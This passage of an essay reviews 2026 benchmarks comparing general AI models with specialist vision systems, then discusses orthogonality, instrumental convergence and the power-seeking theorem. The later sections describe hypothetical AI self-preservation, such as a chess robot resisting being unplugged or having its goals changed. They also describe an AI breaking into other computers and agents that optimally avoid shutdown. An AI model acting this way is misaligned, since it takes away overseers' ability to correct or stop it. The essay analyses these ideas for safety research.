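Vision Banana estimates depth from a single photograph without knowing the camera's focal length, so it relies heavily on the usual sizes of things. Averaged over four datasets, its estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance for 92.9% of pixels, compared with 91.8% for the specialist model Depth Anything 3. On a dataset of driving scenes, it scored only 64.3% on the same measure, compared with 84.0% for another specialist, UniK3D. In an informal test with a phone photograph of a temple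 in Kyoto, it estimated the distance to one point as 13.7 metres, while an online map gave 12.9.

Running an image generator also costs much more computation than running a small specialist, as Gabeur and colleagues acknowledge.

In November 2026 two projects, both named Open Vision Banana, tried to do the same with openly available models. Jadon, Pariza and colleagues (2026), in *Open Vision Banana*, adapted open image generators using public datasets. *Open Vision Banana: An Open Framework for Unified Visual Perception through Generation in RGB Space* (2026) describes the other project, which trained a single small add-on for all tasks on top of an unchanged image-editing model. The resulting system did not match Google's. Its depth maps had nearly the right shape but no reliable scale in metres, and improving segmentation tended to make depth worse. Colour coding alone therefore doesn't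 seem to be enough to reproduce Google's results, which may depend on the strength of Nano Banana Pro or on data that Google hasn't released.

### Other ways to get a visual answer

Some developers attach a specialist segmentation module to a language model, so the language model determines what to look for and the module outlines it. Others have the model give an object's outline as a list of coordinates, or ask it for the depth of one marked point at a time, which is slow.

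In *DenseMLLM*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) read the answer from a general model's internal representation of the picture. The model cuts each picture into small squares and turns every square into a list of numbers. Li and colleagues trained theirs so that these numbers also give a score for each word in the model's vocabulary. If "cat" scores higher than the other categories in the picture, the program labels that square as cat. To estimate depth, they treat distance ranges as words. Their fairly small model scored a mean IoU of 54.2 on ADE20K, a standard segmentation test, compared with 52.3 for an earlier general model that had a special module for the task.

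*MODUS* (Ye, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that can convert between any two of 15 kinds of data, including photographs, depth maps, outlines and text. The paper reports that the model is competitive with specialist models on various tests.

The training data for these models came partly from specialized vision programs. Ye and colleagues used masks and edges based on Segment Anything, and Li and colleagues labeled some of their images with existing segmentation and depth programs. A general model that learns a task this way has relied on specialized programs, so it did not make them unnecessary from the start.

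### Six general models in September 2026

The broadest comparison is *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 28 September 2026). The researchers, most of them at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, used 55 benchmarks to test 34 capabilities in six models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (released less than a month before the paper), Anthropic's Fable 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, and two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max. They gave every model the same images and instructions, and used the strongest suitable reasoning setting.

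They also had to convert the models' answers. The models gave outlines as corner points, which a program filled in, and 3D boxes as a centre, a size and a rotation. For depth maps, the models either supplied surfaces and distances, which a program turned into a map, or wrote code that produced the map.

Rasheed and colleagues compare the results with human scores, "reference models" or both. They have a reference model for 23 of the 34 capabilities, and the best general model beats it on 15. But some of the reference models are themselves general models, not specialists. For locating things in 3D scenes from a description, the reference is the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 46.5 against Astra's 73.8. For medical questions, it is GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released only months before Astra and which scored 81.5 against Astra's 86.0. For reasoning about satellite images, it is GPT-5.4, which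 scored 43.9 against 50.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The references for visual recognition, video understanding and driving scenes also include an older general model.

All six of those comparisons are among the 15 wins. They show that new general models beat old ones, which nobody doubted. Without them, the record is nine wins and eight losses:

| Capability | GPT-6 Astra | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
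| Detection | 89.1 | 78.4 |
| Segmentation | 81.3 | 77.0 |
| 3D detection | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| Finding when something happens in a video | 38.6 | 35.9 |
| Locating organs in 3D medical scans | 73.9 | 59.4 |
| Making an image from a description | 96.2 | 92.6 |
| Editing an image (out of 5) | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Judging image quality | 86.2 | 84.9 |
| Understanding a robot's surroundings | 82.3 | 78.5 |
| Finding the joints of a human body | 75.2 | 83.6 |
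| Depth (error, so lower is better) | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| 3D reconstruction (error, so lower is better) | 1.40 | 0.61 |
| Video segmentation | 84.5 | 91.0 |
| Restoration (decibels) | 17.7 | 30.7 |
| Locating findings in 2D medical images | 61.5 | 81.8 |
| Identifying cells and tissue under a microscope | 23.8 | 57.1 |
| Locating objects in satellite images | 26.4 | 75.5 |

Astra's lead in detection is large, but the test allows sizable errors in position. A box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5, so a box of the right size can be off to one side by a third of its width and still pass. In the EPFL study, putting the specialist's answers through the coarse chain hardly changed the specialist's score at this threshold but cut it from 86.2 to 52.8 at a threshold of 0.75. A high score at 0.5 is therefore good evidence that Astra finds the objects, but weaker evidence that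 it locates their edges precisely.

The segmentation reference combines SAM 3 with a general language model, so it isn't a pure specialist either. Its score of 77.0 matches the one Gabeur and colleagues report for SAM 3 with Gemini on ReasonSeg, so Rasheed and colleagues appear to have used that test, which rewards working out what the question means. If so, Astra's 81.3 is also two points above Vision Banana's 79.3. The result doesn't show how Astra would do against a specialist trained on street scenes.

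The losses vary widely. Astra's result in video segmentation is close to the specialist's and far ahead of the next general model's 57.9. (Rasheed and colleagues give the gap to the specialist as 7.9 points, but their scores make it 6.5.) In 3D reconstruction, Astra's error is about 2.3 times the specialist's. Its score is about a third of the specialist's on satellite images and less than half on microscope images, where it can often find and outline a cell nucleus but not identify its type. People score 82.0 on the microscope test, so the specialist is far from perfect too.

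The gap in restoration is bigger than it looks, because decibels are logarithmic. The measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

PSNR = 10 log<sub>10</sub>(*M*<sup>2</sup>/MSE),

where *M* is the largest value that a pixel can have and MSE is the average squared difference between the restored pixels and the true ones. For the same *M*, a gap of 30.7 − 17.7 = 13 decibels means that the squared errors differ by a factor of 10<sup>1.3</sup>, or about 20. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, a PSNR of 30.7 corresponds to a typical error of about 7 and a PSNR of 17.7 to an error of about 33.

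PSNR can understate the quality of generated images, since a picture that has shifted slightly to one side scores badly even if it looks perfect. But some of the errors were real. In a dark photograph of a bowling alley, the system that included Astra turned four pins into five, put pins on an empty lane and changed the lane number, while the specialist made none of these changes.

In the bowling example, as in generation and editing, Astra wrote instructions for a separate OpenAI image model, GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, which produced the image. Google's, Meta's and Alibaba's models were also paired with image models. These scores therefore reflect a pair of models, and it isn't clear how much of the failure at restoration, or of the success at making and editing images, is due to Astra.

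### How the general models compare with people and with each other

Astra compares best with people at reading and at reasoning about pictures. It scored slightly higher than people on reading text (98.1 against 98.0), and higher on documents and charts (92.8 against 89.3) and on mathematics problems with diagrams (92.5 against 78.7). It did worse than people at counting (82.7 against 94.0), telling similar things apart (86.1 against 96.5) and basic recognition (77.0 against 98.9).

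The six models score similarly on reading, from 93.8 to 98.1, but very differently on locating things. Fable 5 is close behind Astra on text and documents, yet it scored 31.1 on detection, against 89.1 for Astra and 87.0 for Qwen 3.8-Max. On finding the joints of a body, it scored 19.6 to Astra's 75.2. If general ability automatically made a model good at detection, two models this close on text and documents shouldn't differ by 58 points on detection. The difference more likely comes from what each company trained its model to do, though the companies don't publish enough about their training to confirm this.

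### What more reasoning and tools add, and what they cost

Rasheed and colleagues also ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, with and without tools. With more reasoning, it matched the specialists in 3D detection and in generating and editing images, and reached the reference level in reasoning about flat layouts. More reasoning plausibly helps in 3D detection because Astra recognises the object straight away but needs longer to work out its position, size and orientation.

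More reasoning also improved segmentation, up to a point. The paper is inconsistent about how Astra compares with the segmentation specialist: in the discussion of reasoning effort Astra still trails it, but in the main results Astra leads by 4.3 points.

The extra reasoning cost up to 13.22 times as much as the low-effort setting, sometimes for only a small improvement. If a foundry paid one cent per X-ray at low effort, a million X-rays would cost $10,000, or about $132,000 at 13.22 times the price.

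Tools were much cheaper, adding 4% to 20% to the cost in the tests on reading and counting. In counting, for example, Astra could mark each object with a point and then count the points. Tools also helped it with charts and locating findings in 2D medical images.

Some of the most useful tools are specialist models. A segmentation model can pick out the objects for a general model to count, and a depth model can estimate which of two things is nearer. On satellite images, where Astra's own score was 26.4, Rasheed and colleagues report that a dedicated model can substantially improve the result.

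## What stays hard for general models, and are specialised vision systems still needed?

Researchers have also compared general models with people on visual puzzles that most people find easy. The models' failures show what they would still have to learn to see as well as a person. These failures have changed so quickly during 2026 that any list of "hard" tasks could soon be out of date.

### Puzzles that people find easy

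*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 388 questions about pictures like those in children's workbooks. One shows tangled lines leading from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and asks which bin each item goes into. Others ask which shadow matches a figure, or how many blocks are in a stack when some are hidden. The team took the types of puzzle from textbooks for under-12s and tests of visual development, and excluded pictures that needed much reading or cultural knowledge.

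Sixteen adults averaged 94.1% on the test. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model when the test came out in January 2026, scored 49.7%, while GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. Gemini got 20.5% of the block-counting questions right, while the adults got all of them. Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to 80 children at one school. Gemini was the only model that consistently beat the three-year-olds, and it scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds, a difference of about four questions.

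These scores were out of date within months. Alibaba's Qwen team reports in its model card for Qwen3.8-27B that the model scored 65.7% on BabyVision, and 85.6% when it could write and run code. Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier model of the same size, scored 28.9%. With code, the new model still makes more than twice as many errors as the adults (14.4% against 5.9%), but the gap between the best model and the adults has shrunk from 44 points to under 9.

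This result calls for some caution because the developer measured its own model, and because Chen and colleagues put the questions online, so some of them, or very similar puzzles, may have ended up in training data. A model could also improve at workbook puzzles without improving as much at everything that a six-year-old sees. Still, anyone who had concluded in January that such models couldn't do these puzzles would have been wrong by the end of the summer, much as people who relied on Moravec's paradox in 2010 were wrong about object recognition. A low score is therefore weak evidence about models a year later, although it is good evidence about the models tested.

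*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), published in July, introduces a harder test called ActiveVision. It has 17 tasks, with five questions each, and nobody can do the tasks at a glance. One is to count the separate patches of grass in an aerial photograph, and another is to follow a rope through a tangle and list the labels it passes. A program first draws the shapes, so the exact answer is known, and an image generator then turns the drawing into a photorealistic image.

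Three people averaged 96.1% on the 85 questions, taking about half a minute per question. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got nine right, or 10.6%, and Fable 5 got three. With its reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5 got two right whether or not it had the picture.

Zhang and colleagues give credit only for exact answers, so a model that finds 19 patches out of 20 scores the same as one that finds three. But the models' errors went beyond near misses. They left out a larger share of the items when there were more to count. When they had to follow a route, they usually lost it within the first step or two, and no model completed any of the ordered routes exactly. In two of the spot-the-difference tasks, GPT-5.5 answered "none" to nearly everything at its higher reasoning settings and missed every real difference.

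All of this was before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and there is some evidence that Astra is better at following lines. It solved 84% of the line-tracing questions in *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test released in November. But there were only 25 such questions, and Astra had three tries at each.

HumanSightBench has 2,876 questions on subjects that include reading, charts, colours and mirror images. Su and colleagues kept a question only if three people each answered it correctly within one minute and nobody could work out the answer without the picture. They counted a question as solved if any of a model's three tries was right. Astra did best with 65.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.2%. On counting, no model scored above 27.5%.

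One picture has a speech bubble containing the nonsense word "cirto", which all four models in the example misread as "grito", Spanish for "shout". They seem to have given a word that made sense there instead of the one printed.

### Why HumanSightBench makes models look worse

Su and colleagues checked that people could answer the questions, then removed the ones that were already too easy for models. This makes the test more useful for finding weaknesses, but it also means the score doesn't measure vision as a whole.

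Suppose a team collects 10,000 questions that people find easy, and current models reliably solve 7,000 of them. The team throws those away and publishes the other 3,000. A new model that solves the 7,000 easy questions and 65% of the rest will score 65% on the published test. On the original collection it would have scored

(7,000 + 0.65 × 3,000) / 10,000 = 89.5%.

Su and colleagues don't state how many questions they removed, so nobody can do this calculation for the real test. They also don't name the models they used for screening. If Astra was one of them, the screening removed questions that Astra could answer and kept some that only its rivals could answer, which would lower Astra's ranking.

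The selection has the opposite effect on people's scores. A question that one of the three reviewers got wrong usually went back for revision, so people were almost guaranteed to score close to 100% on the final set. Part of the gap between people and models therefore comes from how Su and colleagues chose the questions.

Counting scores depend heavily on the choice of questions. Astra scored 27.5% on counting in HumanSightBench, with three tries, and 82.7% in the 34-capability study by Rasheed and colleagues, so neither number should be quoted as Astra's ability to count. Some HumanSightBench questions may be hard for people too. One asks how many rings in a picture have exactly the same colour as a marked ring, and the answer is 106. It seems unlikely that three people each counted 106 rings in a minute, and the rules were supposed to exclude questions that needed extensive counting.

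### Why models miss what people see

Chen and colleagues think the main problem is that models turn pictures into something like a description before reasoning about them, which they call the "verbalization bottleneck". Such a description can convey "a red car on a road" but not the exact curve of a jigsaw piece. In one puzzle, Gemini had to find the piece that fitted a gap. In its written reasoning, it compared the pieces by whether they had a "shoulder" or a narrow "neck", and it chose the wrong one. A person would probably compare the shapes directly.

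Chen and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 1,400 puzzles of the same kinds, rewarding it for correct answers. Its BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on following lines and routes fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. They suggest that the training mostly taught the model to reason at greater length in words, which doesn't help much in following a line.

I would expect a model that draws its answers to do better if words were the whole problem.

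Chen and colleagues tried this too, by asking image generators to trace the solution on the picture, and none of the three solved any maze. These were different models, so the comparison is loose. Qwen3.8-27B, which also reasons in text, is stronger evidence. It scored 65.7% without code, so whatever models lose by reasoning in words doesn't limit them to the January scores.

Zhang and colleagues put more weight on how many times a model looks at the picture. People move their eyes around a picture, form a guess and go back to check it. Even experts make mistakes when they don't do this. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that radiologists never looked directly at about 30% of the lung nodules they missed. A general model usually encodes the picture once, as a fixed set of numbers. It can return to those numbers while it reasons, but the ActiveVision results suggest it doesn't do this very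 effectively. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the maximum only increased accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%, at nearly a hundred times the cost.

*Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (Yao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea more directly by training models to look again at parts of an image. Each model received a screenshot and an instruction, such as pressing a certain button, and could enlarge up to three parts of the screenshot before pointing to the target. The model first learned to imitate successful examples, then learned by trial and error, with a reward for correct answers and an extra reward for enlarging the right parts.

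The extra reward is the best overlap (IoU) between an enlarged region and the target, minus 0.05 for each region the model enlarges. It is lower still if the model looks at nearly the same place twice or finishes with a worse view than it started with. If a model enlarges two regions with overlaps of 0.4 and 0.6, it gets 0.6 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.5. It gets nothing if its final answer is wrong.

Training by Yao and colleagues raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on finding things in screenshots from 75.0% to 81.2%, and its score on PerceptionBench, which doesn't use screenshots, by 7.1 points. They left the part of the model that encodes pictures unchanged, so the improvement came from choosing better where to look and making better use of the encoded information. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model improved on screenshots but got worse on PerceptionBench.

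This is fairly good evidence that some of the errors come from inspecting the images poorly. That can't be the only cause, because Zhang and colleagues also tested agents that could open and enlarge images without limit. Those agents did so an average of about 20 times per question and still got at least half the questions wrong.

A shortage of suitable training data is the third possible explanation, and the evidence for it is mixed. The 1,400 puzzles didn't help much, but both the puzzle set and the model were small. Qwen's score rose from 28.9% to 65.7% with no increase in model size, and Qwen says the new model uses the same architecture as its Qwen3.5 series. That suggests training made the difference, although the model card doesn't explain what changed. Su and colleagues are more cautious and say that only a training experiment could show whether more data would close the gaps they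 found. The explanations also overlap, since Yao and colleagues used training data to improve how a model looks at images.

### From seeing to acting

A robot has to do something about what it sees. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, tested ten general models on 1,000 cases, which they call the Embodied Agent Arena. Some cases ask about a scene, such as which of two objects is nearer. Planning cases require a series of steps, such as heating an object and then putting it in the right place, and manipulation cases require control of a robot's arm or gripper. These are the success rates of four of the strongest models:

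| Model | Spatial reasoning | Planning | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6% | 70.1% | 44.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.4% | 80.3% | 41.8% |
| Qwen-Max | 68.9% | 36.9% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.5% | 48.4% | 47.8% |

The four models are within about four points of each other on spatial reasoning, but Astra completes more than twice as many planning tasks as Qwen-Max, and Opus 5.5 completes five times as many manipulation tasks. A model's score on questions about a scene is therefore a poor guide to how well it will act in one. Huang and colleagues ran the planning and manipulation tasks only once per model, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

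Acting is harder partly because a task succeeds only if every condition holds at the end. If a task has five conditions and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task only 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 59% of the time. The models in the arena sometimes moved a gripper precisely but left the object behind, or put something on the fixture around a basin instead of in it. When they were allowed to repair their code, the repaired program sometimes ran but still didn't complete the task.

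Some of these failures aren't visual, since some planning tasks give feedback in text or symbols. But they matter to the claim that an AGI would make vision trivial, because people often want a machine to see so that it can act. For example, a warehouse robot that could name every box would still need to be able to stack them on the shelves.

### One camera at 30 frames a second

If a general model becomes as accurate as a specialised one at some task, whether people keep using the specialised model will depend largely on how many images they need to process.

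Take a security camera that records 30 frames a second at 1280 by 720 pixels. Companies charge for general models by the token, a small unit of input or output. The video settings that Qwen recommends for Qwen3.8-27B work out at about 2,000 pixels per token, or 450 tokens for each frame. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, the larger Qwen3.8-Max costs $2 per million tokens of input and $6 per million tokens of output. If it counts tokens in the same way, then sending it every frame for a day takes

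30 × 86,400 × 450 ≈ 1.17 billion tokens,

which costs about $2,330, or $850,000 a year. An answer of 50 tokens per frame would add nearly $780 a day.

A small detector running beside the camera has to process each frame within 33 milliseconds to keep up with video at 30 frames per second. Phones and cameras already run such detectors to find faces to focus on. If a computer that can run the detector costs $1,000, it pays for itself after replacing the general model for about ten hours. The general model's price would have to halve about 11 times before processing the camera's video with it cost a dollar a day.

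The owner could also run a general model locally, such as Qwen3.8-27B, which Qwen has released for anyone to use. By the usual rule of thumb, a model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. At 13,500 tokens a second, a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 730 trillion operations a second, which requires a data-centre processor rather than a chip inside a camera.

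In practice, few people would send every frame. Qwen's default for video is two frames a second, which cuts the cost to about $156 a day. That frame rate is enough to notice a bag left on a platform, but not to steer a car. For many cameras, it would be better to run the small detector on every frame and send only the unclear ones to the general model. If one frame in 10,000 is sent, the general model's input costs about 25 cents a day.

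If the foundry X-rays 1,000 castings a day and each image is 4,000 pixels square, it would pay around $16 a day at the same rate. Hiring an engineer for a month to build a specialist would cost far more than the foundry could save in a year. So although the camera's owner has a very good economic reason to commission a specialist, the foundry has none if a general model finds cracks reliably enough.

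This counts against the claim that general ability alone would make vision so cheap that nobody needs to research it. Specialised systems may not always be cheaper, because prices and hardware change. But a system that can also discuss tax law will usually do more computation per frame than one that only has to find people, and the extra computation accumulates when a camera runs continuously.

### Specialists as tools, and general models that build them

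A general model can also use specialised software. Zhang and colleagues let three coding agents write and run their own vision programs to answer the ActiveVision questions. The agent using Fable 5 got 50.6% right, compared with 3.5% for the model without tools, and the agent using GPT-5.5 got 37.6%, compared with 10.6%. The agents did best at matching shapes, where a program can cut out the template and compare it with the candidates. All three failed every question about counting tangled loops.

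Their programs used standard computer vision methods, such as separating regions by brightness, which often failed on realistic pictures. In one maze, a program mistook a shadowed hedge for an open path and drew a route through it. The agent accepted the route, although a person would have seen the mistake at a glance. Tools can help a model with poor sight a good deal, but the model has trouble telling when they are wrong.

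The agents were also slow, taking 12 to 15 minutes per question, while people needed about half a minute. Each question cost between $2.74 and $7.63. The agents' use of tools supports the claim that an AGI could do a vision task itself, but not that it could have done so without vision research.

A general model could help to train a specialist instead of calling one each time. Yao and colleagues did something close to this. They had a language model write the code for artificial screens, and drawing the screens from that code gave them the exact position of every button. Qwen3.8-Max then worked through the tasks, and they kept only the attempts that ended in the right place. They used about 10,000 of these to start training Qwen3.8-27B and about 35,000 to start training another model. Both were general models, so this isn't quite an AI building a specialist, but the same method would work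 for a small detector.

A general model could label 10,000 frames from the camera, and an engineer could train the detector on those labels. At 450 tokens a frame, the input for the labelling would cost about $9 once, instead of $2,330 every day. The detector would also learn the general model's mistakes, so somebody would still have to check it against labels from another source. The method also works badly where the general model is weak, as Astra is on satellite and microscope images.

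This is the best support so far for the claim that an AGI could *build* a vision system cheaply. It also suggests that specialised vision systems could become more common as general models improve, because a town or farm that could never have paid for a custom detector might be able to afford one.

### Drexler's AI services

The researcher Eric Drexler described a whole economy of this kind in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that AI could become general as a collection of services, each doing a limited job such as translating documents or designing circuits, instead of as the single do-everything agent people often imagine. The collection would also include services that develop new services, so it could take on tasks nobody had planned for.

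In that world, the foundry would ask a development service for a crack detector. The service would gather X-rays, then train, test and deliver a detector that could do nothing else. Drexler expected this because companies automate research and development one step at a time, and because a system with a limited job can be cheaper to run and easier to test.

One objection to Drexler's picture is that a single general model can use what it learns from one task on another, and customers may prefer one system to hundreds. Companies have so far put a great deal of effort into such models, which looks unlike his picture. But these models also pass parts of their work to other software, so what customers see as one system may already be several. Astra writes instructions for a separate image generator, and the ActiveVision agents write small programs for a single picture.

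If Drexler is right, vision could become trivial for the people who use it but not for whoever develops it. The foundry could easily buy a crack-finder, while research on vision would continue inside the development services. Human researchers would become unnecessary only if those services could also find and fix the failures of the systems they built, which is where the ActiveVision agents had the most trouble.

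## Would greater intelligence bring better goals with it?

The argument that an AGI would settle alignment simply by being intelligent fails at a point where the argument about vision holds up fairly well. People who make this argument assume that greater intelligence brings better goals, so that a system clever enough to do everything else would also work out what is worth doing, and do it.

### Why sight is useful for almost any goal

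Suppose a robot can open only one of two crates. One holds 100 kg of steel wire and the other is empty. If the robot guesses, it gets 50 kg on average. If it can see inside the crates first, it always gets 100 kg, so looking gains it 50 kg on average. That gain is the same whether the robot wants the wire for hospital beds, paperclips or bombs.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent with almost any goal has reason to seek better information. In the standard model, the value of a piece of information is the expected result of the best decision with it, minus the expected result of the best decision without it. This value is never negative, because an agent can ignore what it has learned, and it is zero if the information could never change a decision. An agent with almost any goal therefore has some reason to improve its sight, provided that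 doing so doesn't take too many resources.

Bostrom mentions one exception, the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its brain. A system whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi might also have little use for vision, at least until it needed to find more computers.

A capable system that sees badly has a reason to fix its sight, because seeing well helps it achieve its other goals. Those goals don't give it a similar reason to start caring about people. A paperclip maker that began to care about human welfare for its own sake would make fewer paperclips whenever the two conflicted, so its present goal gives it a reason not to change.

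### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. He named the orthogonality thesis, which concerns final goals. He pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, so an agent's position on one doesn't determine its position on the other. A superintelligent system's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

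He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His conclusion rests partly on this definition, which leaves out any sense of which ends are worth having.

The thesis also draws on the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. People who believe a building is on fire head for the exit only because they don't want to burn. If Hume was right, a system could learn every fact, including facts about right and wrong, and still not acquire a new final goal.

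Bostrom thinks the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves. A strong enough desire could outweigh those beliefs, or a system might become extremely intelligent without ever forming them. Its workings might also be so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as a belief or a desire.

Bostrom also discusses a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on any other day. Parfit argues that this preference is irrational. Bostrom doesn't dispute that, but points out that the man could still be brilliant at planning.

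In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal takes twenty years to look up can't get much done. He therefore defends a version limited to goals that are simple enough to use and don't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

One of his arguments concerns an "oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. Suppose engineers connect it to a much less intelligent system whose goal is to make paperclips. The second system uses the oracle to predict the result of each possible action, then picks the one that yields the most paperclips. The combined system pursues paperclips with superhuman foresight. So anyone who denies the thesis has to say that nobody could build such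 an oracle, even though every superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions.

A defender of automatic morality could reply that the oracle would itself become moral and refuse to help. That would follow only if the ability to predict always came with a wish to do good, and it is hard to see why it would.

### Possible, buildable, easy and likely

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for several claims of different strength:

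- Highly intelligent systems with almost any goal are possible.
- If people can build highly intelligent systems at all, they could build ones with almost any goal.
- Systems with strange or harmful goals would be as easy to build as systems with good ones, or easier.
- Developers are likely to build a system with harmful goals.

The first claim in the list is enough to refute "intelligence guarantees alignment". A guarantee must hold for every possible system of sufficient intelligence, so a single possible exception disproves it.

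But that claim doesn't establish how likely misalignment is. The chance that a real AGI has bad goals depends on how its developers choose and train it. Similarly, a printer can set any sequence of letters in type, yet nearly all printed books contain readable sentences because writers choose what goes into them.

Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis is about logical possibility and doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence some chosen goal would be easy. In his conclusion he adds that a system that cares only about the digits of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. This belongs with the third claim on the list and needs evidence about engineering. It was a natural guess if programmers were going to write goals by hand, since pi can be defined in a few lines, unlike human welfare. It is less clearly right for systems that learn from large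 amounts of human writing.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises writers who defend the modest claim and then rely on a much stronger one, which makes hostile AI seem more probable than their argument supports. That is a fair complaint about careless uses of the thesis, but Armstrong is more careful. He writes that for AI designers the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence won't ensure good goals, so they have to work on the goals directly.

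### What systems with different goals would have in common

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that even intelligent systems with very different goals would share certain tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. People could therefore predict some things about such a system without knowing its goal.

Omohundro's usual example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Nobody has given it an instinct for survival, but it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it would then play no more chess. According to his website, Self-Aware Systems, it would resist an owner who wanted to make it play checkers as well, because that would take time away from chess. And if it learned that other computers could improve its play, it would have a reason to break into them.

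Bostrom calls this pattern "instrumental convergence". His list of widely useful subgoals includes staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even a modest goal can lead a system to acquire resources. A system whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring equipment to recheck the count. Each check would add very little certainty, but if further checks don't set back any of the system's goals, it has no reason to stop.

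He adds several qualifications. Resources may not be worth the effort for a system that can't get them easily, and a system with powerful rivals may have none left to take. An agent might even deliberately change its own final goals, for instance to show others that it will keep its promises.

A 2018 post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, *The fantasies around basic AI drives*, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the moves it searches. The program can't plan to stop anyone from unplugging it, because unplugging isn't a move in chess. This is true of ordinary chess programs, however fast the computer. But the objection doesn't apply to a system that plans over actions in the world, as an AGI that could do any desk job would have to. Some of today's general models already write and run their own programs or direct a robot's arm.

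A system can also have instrumental reasons to behave well. A paperclip maker that depends on people for electricity has a reason to be useful to them. Bostrom warns against relying on this, because the reason lasts only as long as the dependence. If the system came to expect more paperclips without people than with them, the same goal would give it a reason to work against them.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

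Omohundro and Bostrom made their argument informally. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a mathematical version of it. The proof uses a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states. Each state carries a reward, and the agent's actions determine the chances of which state comes next. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

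They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it roughly by how well an agent could do on average if its rewards were random. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever can expect an average reward of 1/2. An agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there can expect 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such numbers.

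A small example shows how the theorem works. A robot can either switch off for good or stay on and settle in one of three rooms. Its only goal is to maximize its long-run average reward. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four outcomes, one to each, in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. Switching off gets the top reward in 6 of them, so staying on is best in the other 18.

The proof works by swapping rewards and does not depend on the agent having human instincts. Whenever "off" is the best outcome, swapping its reward with a room's produces an arrangement in which the room is best. Each arrangement that favours shutdown is therefore matched by at least one that favours staying on. Turner and colleagues prove that this holds for any set of rewards, as long as the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. Most arrangements therefore favour keeping options open, and when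 the goal is long-run average reward, most favour avoiding shutdown.

"Most" here means most of the possible arrangements of the rewards, all counted equally, but developers pick rewards for a purpose. For example, a company that sells robot vacuum cleaners can reward them for stopping when someone presses the button. Turner and colleagues make this point too, but add that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful kinds of power-seeking.

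The theorem also assumes that an agent follows an optimal policy and can tell exactly which state it is in, and real systems rarely do either. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision-maker is "retargetable" if changing a setting, such as its reward function, redirects it towards different outcomes. If many more outcomes require power than don't, most settings will lead such a system to seek power. Turner applies this to trained systems only "insofar as" they optimise the reward they were trained on, and whether they do is a separate question.

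So the theorem is good evidence that power-seeking doesn't require a strange or malicious goal. Neither the theorem nor the orthogonality thesis shows how likely misalignment is in the systems companies build.

### Could a system reason its way to morality?

Many philosophers are moral realists, who think some things are right or wrong whatever anyone believes about them. A realist can make a serious case that intelligence would improve a system's goals. We expect a superintelligence to know that 17 is a prime number. If "needless suffering is bad" is also a truth, a system far better than people at discovering truths should discover it too. And if understanding that an act is wrong gives any rational agent a motive not to do it, the system would avoid causing needless suffering.

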